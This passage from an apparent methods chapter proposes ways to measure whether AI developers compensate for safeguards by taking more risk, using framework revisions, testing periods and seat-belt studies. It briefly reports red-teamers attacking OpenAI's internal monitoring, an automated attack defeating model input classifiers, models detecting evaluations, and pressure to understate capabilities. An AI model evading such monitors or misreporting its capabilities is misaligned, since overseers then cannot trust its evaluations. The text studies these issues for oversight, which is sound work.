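A researcher can code each change to a safety framework as looser, stricter or neutral. A change is looser if the new text allows a training run or release that the old text would have blocked, stricter if it blocks something the old text allowed, and neutral if it does neither. One revision can contain changes in both directions, so each change needs its own row. Rules about what the company must publish need a separate code, because publishing more does not by itself stop a release.

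The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework split up an earlier category, Model Autonomy, that had covered several dangers together. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own, with High and Critical thresholds. It moved two other parts of the old category, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to a list of research topics without such thresholds. The research topics can still affect a decision, but only a tracked category can trigger the framework's main requirements.

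In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported. The company said it would keep its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals. The table codes the main changes in both revisions.

| Revision | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
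| OpenAI, April 2025 | Made AI self-improvement a separate category | Neutral |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication research topics | Looser limits |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed weaker requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections | Looser limits |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | Looser limits, unless Anthropic has a substantial lead |
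| Anthropic, February 2026 | Introduced regular Risk Reports that include its reasons for proceeding | Stricter disclosure |

Adding up scores of −1 for each looser change and +1 for each stricter one would be misleading. Anthropic's two changes would cancel out, and the revision would look neutral even though the company had given up its most important promise.

Because of the exception for a substantial lead, Anthropic's policy can now become stricter or looser without any change to its text, depending on how close its rivals are. A researcher therefore has to record the rivals' progress as well as the policy's wording. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake that progress for a change in Anthropic's willingness to take risks.

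The reasons for a revision matter too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened. He also argued that Anthropic would lose credibility on risk if it stopped training frontier models while others continued. If these were the real reasons, Anthropic was responding to governments and competitors rather than to better safeguards, so the revision would not count as risk compensation.

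The data should include the number of days from each policy change to the next major release, because the timing of a change can be as informative as its direction. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page on AI companies, dates version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to 14 May 2025. That version changed which insider threats the company's ASL-3 security standard covers. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a stricter set of safeguards than the ASL-2 that earlier models had needed. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. A change so close to a release raises the suspicion that the company fitted the rule to the model. The people who code the text should not know the release dates, so that this suspicion doesn't influence their judgement.

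A framework's text still records only what a developer has promised. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it postponed training its next model and moved more than 100 technical staff to other projects, including alignment, according to Rojas. A researcher who used only the text would have expected the opposite.

### Whether a model crossed a threshold

The variable for capability thresholds needs at least three values: crossed, not crossed, and not ruled out. A yes-or-no column cannot describe most threshold decisions. For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and the more capable Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution, because it had not established whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 should therefore be coded as "not ruled out", as should OpenAI's Astra, which the company could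 not rule out as a Critical cyber risk.

The values also depend on who made the judgement and on what evidence. METR (2026) explains that Anthropic's tests of research ability were no longer hard enough to be informative for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. A researcher should therefore put less weight on a "not crossed" based on a small survey than on one based on a hard test, though METR's criticism does not mean that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

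Anthropic's next report produced a clearer disagreement. The company said in public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A dataset should have one column for the company's public judgement and another for the outside reviewer's.

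Thresholds with similar names can be set at very different levels. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold would pass a threshold set at a twofold speedup but fall well short of this test. Comparing how many thresholds each developer has crossed would therefore mostly reflect differences in their definitions. Following one threshold at one company over time is safer, but only while its definition stays the same.

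A looser rule can also make a company's judgements more candid. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who helped create the policy, said that Anthropic's earlier commitments had created pressure to understate capabilities in internal assessments. If that pressure has eased, Anthropic could record more threshold crossings after February 2026 even if the models would have met the same criteria before.

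### Measuring the depth of red-teaming

The basic unit for red-teaming is the tester day, one person testing for one working day. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise in which one METR employee and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. That is about 30 tester days, or 15 working days for each of two people. Earlier in 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring, which is about 15 tester days. Recording only the length of each exercise would hide that the OpenAI one involved twice as much work.

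The public record is often too vague for this calculation. More than 70 experts from Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 over "several weeks", according to the *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* list. The total could be 70 tester days if each expert spent one day, or 1,050 if each worked full-time for three weeks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so these experts should not count as independent testers.

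The number of independent organisations that tested a model needs its own column, because different groups look for different problems. A count from any single source will probably be too low. For example, METR's *Updates* page lists its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but not those of Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which METR published separately.

The access testers get can matter more than how long they have. A rough scale could give 1 to testers who can only send a model requests, 2 to those who can also read its reasoning, 3 to those who also get internal information from the company, and 4 to those who work inside the company's systems. METR's (2026) evaluation of Mythos 5.1 would score 3. METR could see the model's reasoning during its ten business days of access, and Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with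 a staff member. The exercise on OpenAI's monitoring would score 4.

The computing power used in testing shows how many attacks the testers could try, but outsiders have trouble finding out how much was used. Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The number of attack attempts could serve as a rough substitute where a system card gives it.

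The most useful column may be the share of serious findings that the developer fixed before release, because even long testing does not make a model safer if it changes nothing. After the exercise on its monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. The data should therefore distinguish fixes reported by the developer from fixes confirmed by an outsider.

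### Have testing periods become shorter?

The table gives reported testing periods for ten releases. The figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from METR, and the others come from the *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* list. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

| Model | Date | Tester | Reported period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
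| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
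| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Starting the series with GPT-4 would misleadingly suggest that testing time fell from seven months to the eight days reported for GPT-5.5. The seven months is roughly the time between OpenAI starting to recruit outside experts and GPT-4's launch in March 2023, whereas the eight days is how long one organisation ran one kind of test on GPT-5.5.

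The collapse in testing time disappears when we compare the same tester and developer. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, then 7 days with GPT-4.5, about three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with Anthropic's models also rose, from about a week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ten business days for Mythos 5.1. However, the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days for Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for Opus 4.6. These figures show no general trend, but there are too few of them to reveal a modest one.

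They also don't show whether OpenAI shortened its own safety reviews in 2025, as the press reported at the time, because an outside evaluator can get more time while the company's staff get less.

The periods in the table are short. The European Union's code of practice says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most serious risks, and all ten periods were shorter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop its experiments.

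### Why the numbers can change when testing does not

Developers choose what to disclose. The *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* list includes only models with a published testing period, and many other models had outside tests of unknown length. If companies are more willing to publish long periods than short ones, the published average will be higher than the true one.

Selective publication could easily produce false evidence of risk compensation. Suppose developers release ten models, five after 20 days of testing and five after 5 days, so the true average is 12.5 days. They publish all the long periods but only one of the short ones, which gives an average of (5 × 20 + 5) ÷ 6, or 17.5 days. A new safety law then requires them to publish every period. The published average falls to 12.5 days, and developers appear to have cut testing by 29% in response to the law, although only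 their reporting has changed.

One remedy is to report a range. If no period can exceed 20 days, the four missing periods add between 0 and 80 days to the published total of 105. The true average is then between 10.5 and 18.5 days. The range is wide, but a study that still finds an effect under the least favourable assumption has a much stronger result.

Developers can also influence what outsiders publish. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment of its research and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR wrote the first draft and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the text. Evaluators also know that their future access may depend on staying on good terms with the company. For each report, a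 researcher should record who could change the text and whether the evaluator could reveal the changes.

Changes in reporting format cause gaps in the data. When a company moves a subject from its system cards to a separate risk report, a researcher who reads only the system cards may think the company has stopped testing. Researchers therefore need to code "not reported" separately from zero. Sources may also use different units. OpenAI reported in its system card that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. These may be the same period if OpenAI counted only working days, but if it meant calendar days, METR's figure is 40% longer.

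Testers can also do more in a day than they used to, because they can automate much of the work. In early 2026 the UK institute introduced the first automated attack to get past OpenAI's input classifier and the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models, according to Transformer. Those classifiers stop the vast majority of human attackers. An afternoon with such a tool might reveal more than weeks of manual work, so testing could improve even as the number of tester days falls.

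However, more capable models need harder tests. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a limit on what the model could do, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to show one. The same tasks might have been demanding a year earlier, so a developer that keeps its testing constant may be learning less about each new model.

Researchers could deal with both problems by planting weaknesses in a system, without telling the testers, and measuring how many each test finds. If they planted 40, and a ten-day manual test found 20 while a five-day automated test found 30, the automated test would be more thorough despite being shorter. This method requires the developer's cooperation, and the planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

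The length of a report is an even poorer guide to the depth of an evaluation than the length of a test. A system card can contain hundreds of results from benchmarks that the model was always going to pass. The 212 scores for Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic, and METR's tests covered only a few tasks. An automated count of pages or scores would make the Mythos 5.1 evaluation look much deeper than the one for Mythos 5, although much of the difference was information Anthropic supplied.

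### Predicting misbehaviour before release

These variables describe what a developer did, but calculating the offset ratio requires measuring the risk that resulted. Ordinary safety tests give little help with this because they cover few situations and often differ from normal use, and because models can often detect that they are being tested.

Deployment simulation is a more direct way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off before one of the model's replies. The new model then writes that reply, and the researchers check a large number of these replies for misbehavior.

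Researchers tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series. They registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcome, and studied three earlier models retrospectively. The simulations gave informative estimates of how often the models misbehaved after release, and these were better than estimates based on conversations chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. The models also suspected a test about as often in the simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

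A registered prediction would be especially valuable to a study of risk compensation because it records how much risk the developer believed it was taking, which is otherwise very hard to find out. If a developer exceeded its framework's limit, comparing the prediction with the rate that monitoring finds after release would show whether the developer did so knowingly or through overconfidence.

The predicted rate also has to be multiplied by the number of conversations people have with the model. Suppose an old model gives 10 harmful replies per million conversations and has 100 million conversations a year, which makes 1,000 harmful replies. A new safeguard cuts the rate to 4 per million. With the same use, harmful replies would fall by 600, to 400. But the developer trusts the safeguard and opens the model to many more customers, so conversations rise to 300 million. Even at the lower rate,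 that makes 1,200 harmful replies, 200 more than with the old model. The offset ratio is therefore 1 + 200 ÷ 600, or about 1.3.

The method is weakest on rare disasters. If a simulation of 100,000 conversations finds no case of one kind of misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce about 3,000 cases in 100 million conversations. Past conversations may also contain few skilled attackers, who will behave differently once a more capable model is available.

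Simulating AI agents is harder still, because agents run programs and read files, and the researchers have to imitate the results realistically. They made progress on this even for complex tasks, but it remains the method's main difficulty. A developer could simulate its internal agents the same way, using records of their earlier work. Outsiders do not have those records, but for public models they can start from published collections of chats, and simulations based on these remained informative.

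## Comparing places and dates with different laws

Road safety researchers have tried for fifty years to work out what drivers would have done without a safety measure, and many have used laws to do it. A legislature can change the safety of millions of drivers on a known date while a neighboring state changes nothing, so researchers can compare the two states before and after that date. The first studies compared only dates, but later ones compared both dates and places, and most of those found much less risk compensation.

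### Peltzman's projection

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman (1975) examined whether the devices had saved that many people.

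Peltzman fitted an equation to data from the years before the rules, relating the death rate to factors such as income and the share of young drivers. He used it to predict how many people would have died in the regulated years if the old pattern had continued. He then estimated the rules' effect by comparing this prediction with the actual number of deaths. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that the research assistant who did the calculation couldn't find any benefit.

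A modest error in predicting how many people would have died without the rules can make partial compensation look complete. Suppose 100 people die in a regulated year. The engineers' figure implies that 120 would have died without the devices if everyone had driven the same way. Peltzman's equation predicted about 100 deaths without the rules, so the rules had saved almost nobody and the offset ratio was close to 1. But if the right prediction was 110, the rules saved 10 people when the engineers would have expected about 18 (a sixth of 110), and the ratio drops to 0.45.

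Peltzman also looked at pedestrians. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts lead to more pedestrian deaths, the likely reason is that people are driving more dangerously. According to his abstract, quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, the figures over time implied that the rules had saved some car occupants but had led to more pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents. The pattern did not appear when he compared places instead of years. In a longer monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which is a weaker claim than complete compensation.

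### Why the reanalyses disagreed

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, challenged Peltzman's evidence about people outside cars. Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among them, and motorcyclists' deaths depend on how many motorcycles are on the road and whether riders have to wear helmets. Robertson changed the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed some of Peltzman's proxy measures. The revised model showed that regulation had reduced deaths, and Robertson found no effect on pedestrians.

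In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes Peltzman's reply, H. C. Joksch reconstructed Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) reported that reasonable changes to the model altered the result considerably. Its own analysis estimated that the rules saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

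Other economists used the same general approach but got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the engineering benefits of the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Estimates of the offset ratio for the same set of rules were therefore about 1 (Peltzman), well below 1 (Crandall and Graham), and about 0 (Garbacz).

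Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still expects any regulation to cause some offsetting behaviour, and notes that his critics mostly dispute the amount.

Researchers can observe only one history of the United States. Several equations can fit a couple of decades of annual figures equally well but disagree about what would have happened next. A researcher who projected OpenAI's testing periods from its earlier releases would have even less data.

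Studying more places helps only if the researcher can account for their differences. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, compared more than 2,600 American counties in 1970 and 1980. A statistical test showed that comparing counties within a single year would have given biased answers, because the counties differed in ways the data did not record. After correcting for this, Keeler found no significant effect of safety-device rules on deaths and took that as some support for compensation. This support is weak because imprecise data can also hide a real benefit.

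### Adding a place without the law

In 1982 the Canadian province of Newfoundland began requiring drivers to wear seat belts. Nova Scotia, another Atlantic province, had no such law at the time. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) compared drivers in the two provinces before and after the change. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and did not change in Nova Scotia.

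Lund and Zador observed how fast drivers traveled, how closely they followed the car in front, how small a gap they accepted when turning across oncoming traffic, and how they responded to a yellow light. Because they measured behavior, they did not have to wait for enough deaths to compare. The behaviors changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that on four-lane expressways Newfoundland's drivers slowed down compared with Nova Scotia's, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

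This design is called difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from another:

effect of the law = (change in the place with the law) − (change in the place without it)

The table applies it to deaths in two imaginary states.

| People killed in a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants, state with a belt law | 400 | 330 | −70 |
| Car occupants, state without one | 400 | 380 | −20 |
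| Pedestrians and cyclists, state with a belt law | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, state without one | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The law saved 50 car occupants but led to the deaths of 10 more pedestrians and cyclists, a net gain of 40 lives. A simple before-and-after comparison would give a figure of 70 occupants saved, because it would include 20 who would have survived without the law, perhaps thanks to better hospitals.

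We can also calculate an offset ratio from the table if we assume that careless driving raised occupants' deaths by the same 10% as deaths outside cars. Without the extra carelessness, 300 occupants would have died rather than 330, so the direct effect was 80 fewer deaths. The actual reduction was 40, so the offset ratio is 1 − 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. Unlike Peltzman's calculation, this calculation doesn't require an engineer's estimate.

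The subtraction works only if both places would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this directly, but it is easier to believe if the two places had changed by similar amounts for years before the law. Lund and Zador compared only two provinces, so a local event could have distorted their result. For example, a police campaign in Newfoundland that year could have slowed drivers down and hidden some compensation. Drivers might also have compensated in ways that Lund and Zador didn't measure, such as choosing to drive in worse weather.

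Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, reduced the first problem by matching each of eight American states that had adopted a belt law with a neighbour that had not, such as New York with Pennsylvania. They also compared people in the front and back seats. The laws applied only to the front seats, so back-seat passengers were exposed to any change in driving without having to wear a belt. The death rate in the front seats fell by 8.7%. The rates for back-seat passengers and for people outside cars did not change when the laws began.

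The average death rate among people outside cars was 37% lower in the months after the seat belt laws than in the months before. Comparing only these averages would have been misleading, because the difference could easily be mistaken for evidence that belts make drivers more careful. Wagenaar and colleagues found that the laws made no difference to this rate once they accounted for the earlier pattern of deaths, including a sharp drop in 1982 that they attributed partly to a recession.

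### Using laws to isolate the effect of belts

By 1997 every American state except New Hampshire had passed a seat belt law, but in different years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav used a panel, which is data that follow the same places over time. It covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia annually from 1983 to 1997. It included the share of people who wore belts, mostly from roadside counts, so Cohen and Einav could study the effect of belt use itself.

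People are more likely to wear seat belts where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives. This makes danger a confounder. Cohen and Einav estimated the relationship in three ways, each adjusted for factors such as income and speed limits. The table shows each method's estimate of the change in deaths per billion miles driven when belt use rises by 10 percentage points.

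| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states with one another | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Comparing changes within states | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| Comparing changes in belt use that laws caused | −0.52 | +0.07 |

The top row suggests that seat belts increase deaths among both wearers and pedestrians, which looks like large compensation. Garbacz found almost no compensation in 1985 but later accepted the theory because of similar correlations. Cohen and Einav attributed those results to the confounder.

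Comparing changes within states removes the effect of permanent differences between them, such as icy roads, but it doesn't help when a state responds to a bad year by promoting belts. Cohen and Einav therefore used belt laws as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes belt use but has no other connection with deaths.

Cohen and Einav first estimated how much seat belt laws raised belt use. It rose by about 22 percentage points under primary enforcement, which lets police stop a car just because someone isn't wearing a belt, and by about 11 under secondary enforcement, which lets police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else. Cohen and Einav then related deaths only to the part of belt use that could be predicted from the laws.

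Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 1.2 per billion miles and raised belt use by 22 points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.55 lives saved per billion miles for every 10-point rise in belt use, close to the 0.52 from the full method.

This comparison works only if the timing of the laws is unrelated to trends in deaths. Cohen and Einav argued that the timing depended on crowded legislative calendars and disputes over individual rights, and they found no statistical link between earlier death rates and the passage of a law. The laws must also affect deaths only by changing seat belt use. If a state launched a general road safety campaign alongside its law, the campaign might also make drivers more careful, and the estimate would be wrong.

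The right-hand column is the test for careless driving. Cohen and Einav could not distinguish the +0.07 from zero, so they concluded there was no significant evidence of compensation. But the margin of error runs up to about +0.21, and an effect that large would mean the extra deaths outside cars equaled about 40% of the lives saved inside them. Even with about 5,000 deaths a year outside cars, the data can't rule out a fair amount of compensation.

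They also found that primary laws were associated with a rise of about 9% in deaths outside cars when they measured deaths in percentage terms, which they couldn't explain. They doubted that careless driving was the cause, because the rise disappeared when they measured deaths in absolute terms and did not fit their results on belt use.

Another of Cohen and Einav's findings shows how a bad forecast can be mistaken for compensation. The federal road safety agency expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising belt use from 68% to 90%, but they estimated between 1,500 and 3,000. If the agency's figure were the true direct effect, the offset ratio would be between about 0.46 and 0.73. Cohen and Einav instead attributed the gap to the agency having measured belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than on the road. A study of AI developers would be even more prone to this mistake, because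 estimates of how much a safeguard reduces risk are much rougher than those for seat belts.

### When laws start in different years

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended the data to 2019, adding 22 years in which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also addressed a problem economists had only recently worked out. When places adopt a law at different times, the standard method uses early adopters as part of the comparison for late ones, even though the early adopters may still be responding to their own law.

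Suppose a seat belt law cuts deaths by 4% in its first year and by 8% from then on, and one state adopts it a year before another. When the second state's law starts, deaths there fall by 4 points. In the same year, deaths in the first state fall by another 4 points as the effect of its law grows from 4% to 8%. Subtracting one change from the other gives zero, so the law appears to have no effect even though it reduces deaths in both states.

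Sun and Abraham's estimator avoids this by comparing adopters only with states that never had the law. Anderson and colleagues used both this and the standard method, and found that primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. With the newer method, the estimated reduction was about 4.5% in the first year and 8% after four or more years, so the effect seems to grow over time. Secondary laws had a weaker effect that depended on the method. Before states adopted primary laws, their death rates followed similar trends to those elsewhere, which supports the parallel trends assumption.

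The study's main results show no effect on deaths among people outside cars, but some of its alternative analyses do. When the analysis gave more weight to states with more people, a move from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions. The paper describes this as consistent with risk compensation.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers responded. The belt-law studies, except the one in Newfoundland, also use aggregate data. Their designs are still much stronger than Peltzman's, and their results make it very unlikely that drivers compensate fully for seat belts, though a small offset remains possible.

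### Three AI laws as natural experiments

A natural experiment is a change that researchers can use as if it were an experiment, though nobody made it for research. Three laws on frontier AI look promising for this because they take effect on different dates in different places.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
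| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days | 1 January 2027 |

All three determine which models they cover partly by how much computing power was used in training. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

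A study modelled on the Newfoundland study would track a few things developers do, such as how many days they give outside testers or how soon they start using a model internally. It would then compare the change at developers covered by a law with the change at developers not covered. Tracking behaviour is worth copying because testing periods are easier to observe than catastrophes, and researchers can measure them after every release.

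Cohen and Einav used seat belt laws as an instrument, but doing the same with AI safety laws would be much harder. A belt law requires one simple action, while SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, so the law may have changed few of their safeguards, leaving almost no effect to measure in the first stage of the calculation.

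SB 53 can also affect risk-taking without changing any safeguard. A company that has to report incidents and cannot punish whistleblowers has more reason to be careful. Suppose a new safeguard would lead a developer to cut testing by three days, but fear of a public incident leads it to add three. Testing time would stay the same, and a researcher who used the law as an instrument for the safeguard would wrongly conclude that the developer had not compensated for it. It makes more sense to present the result as the effect of the whole law, not of the safeguard alone.

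### Harm to people the safeguard does not protect

Peltzman and his successors studied harm to pedestrians because careless drivers endanger them and seat belts don't protect them. To apply the same method to AI, a researcher needs a safeguard that reduces some of a model's dangers and leaves others unchanged. For example, a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons doesn't protect people from criminals who use the model to commit fraud. If the classifier makes the developer confident enough to release a more capable model sooner, fraud should increase.

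Suppose fraud rises from 20 to 26 confirmed cases per billion conversations after a developer adds the classifier, and from 20 to 24 at a rival that adds nothing. Difference-in-differences attributes the 2 extra cases per billion to the classifier. The researcher should also compare the total number of cases in the same way, in case the developer has given many more people access.

Fraud is a poor stand-in for pedestrian deaths, though, because people who misuse AI can switch from one kind of misuse to another. Someone the classifier stops from asking about pathogens might ask for help with a scam instead. Fraud would then rise even if the developer were just as careful as before. The opposite error is also possible, because a developer that builds a classifier for biology may strengthen its other defences in the same project. That would protect potential fraud victims, and the comparison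 assumes they are unprotected. Robertson's complaint about motorcycles also applies, since fraud depends on bank security and much else besides AI.

Accidents may be better to measure than misuse. For example, AI agents sometimes delete files that their users wanted to keep. The biology classifier doesn't prevent this, and users it blocks have no reason to cause it. If accidental deletions became more common after the classifier was introduced, but not at rival developers, haste by the developer would be a plausible explanation. The researcher would still have to adjust for changes in how much people use agents, just as road researchers divide deaths by miles driven.

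The same idea applies to safeguards inside a company. Monitoring that protects a developer's own code might encourage the developer to give its agents more freedom, including internet access. Like the pedestrians, outside companies would then bear the added risk, because the agents could break into their systems.

Incomplete data is a bigger obstacle. American police record nearly every road death, and Cohen and Einav's estimate still had a wide margin of error. Nobody has a comparably complete record of harm from AI. The new laws will produce more reports of serious incidents, but the extra reports will also make incidents look more common than before, much as better record-keeping may have inflated the death count after the Nigerian helmet law. A researcher should therefore use a measure that existed before the law and that the law did not change, such as complaints to a company's customer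 support, if the company will share them.

### Why the comparison breaks down for AI developers

The laws cover the same few companies almost everywhere. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and California's and New York's laws also apply to companies based elsewhere. A developer also tends to train one model and sell it around the world. If California's law leads a company to test its models for 14 days instead of 10, the models people use in Texas get the extra four days too. A comparison of the two states would then show no effect, even though the law had increased testing in both. Lund and Zador could compare Newfoundland with Nova Scotia because Newfoundland's seat belt law didn't make Nova Scotians buckle up.

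Comparing companies instead of places requires developers that the laws don't cover, and these have little in common with the developers that the laws do cover. University laboratories and small start-ups do not train frontier models. A Chinese company that sells only at home may train very capable ones, but how fast it releases them depends on its supply of chips and its own government's rules. There is no good reason to think that any of these developers would have followed the same path as OpenAI or Anthropic if the laws had never passed. Researchers could plot the trends from before the laws, as Anderson and colleagues did, but a company with three or four major releases a year provides only a few data points. The usual margins of error are also unreliable with so few companies.

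AI developers also prepare for laws before they take effect. They can adjust their release schedules and have lawyers who read bills, whereas few drivers change how they drive because a seat belt law will start in three months. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months before it took effect, and the EU adopted its AI Act more than a year before the duties for general-purpose models began.

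The baseline should end before companies could see the law coming, because they may change their testing before it takes effect. Suppose a developer usually gives outside testers 10 days. After a law is signed, it rushes out two models with 5 days of testing each, then goes back to 10 days once the law is in force. The law cut testing for two models and changed nothing after that, but a study comparing the months just before and just after the start date would find that it doubled testing. If the developer had instead complied early, giving testers 14 days from the signing onwards, the same study would find no effect. When a bill spends a year in the legislature, it is hard to say when companies could first see the law coming.

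The EU's rules gave developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025, because models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify, which suggests that it did not value the extra time much. One release isn't enough to show whether developers hurried, but a researcher could check whether launches clustered in the last weeks of July.

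Cohen and Einav could argue that the timing of seat belt laws depended on the legislative calendar rather than on what was happening on the roads, but AI laws are partly a response to growing capabilities. Developers also influence what the laws contain by lobbying. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after objections from much of the industry, and SB 53 stays closer to what leading developers were already doing. A study might find that SB 53 had little effect because the legislature chose requirements that the companies could easily meet.

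Finally, the laws arrive too close together to separate their effects. Comparing the year before SB 53 took effect with the year after would mix its effects with those of the EU's duties and fines, which also started in that period, and the White House Accord. Adams made a similar objection about Britain's seat belt law, which took effect at the same time as new breath tests for drunk drivers. Companies' own decisions also complicate the comparison. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Someone looking only at dates might conclude that the law had made the company less cautious, although Anthropic gave other reasons.

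A narrower comparison, between the dates a model is released in the United States and in Europe, avoids some of these problems. Developers sometimes release a model in the United States first, and differences in capability cannot explain the delay because the model is the same in both places. Suppose that after the EU's duties begin, the average delay grows from 5 days to 25 for the most powerful models, and from 5 to 10 for smaller models, which have lighter duties. The delay has grown by 15 days more for the most powerful models. Europe's privacy and competition laws are a less likely explanation for that difference, since they apply to models of both sizes. But the delay only measures when Europeans get access. It would not reflect any extra risk the developer takes while training the model or using it internally, because those stages follow the same schedule for the whole world.

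## Giving a safeguard to some and not to others

Researchers who study laws are limited to the comparisons that legislation makes possible. If they can assign a safety device at random, the people with it and the people without it should be alike on average, even in their taste for risk. The best-known experiment of this kind on risk compensation took place in a taxi fleet.

### The Munich taxi drivers

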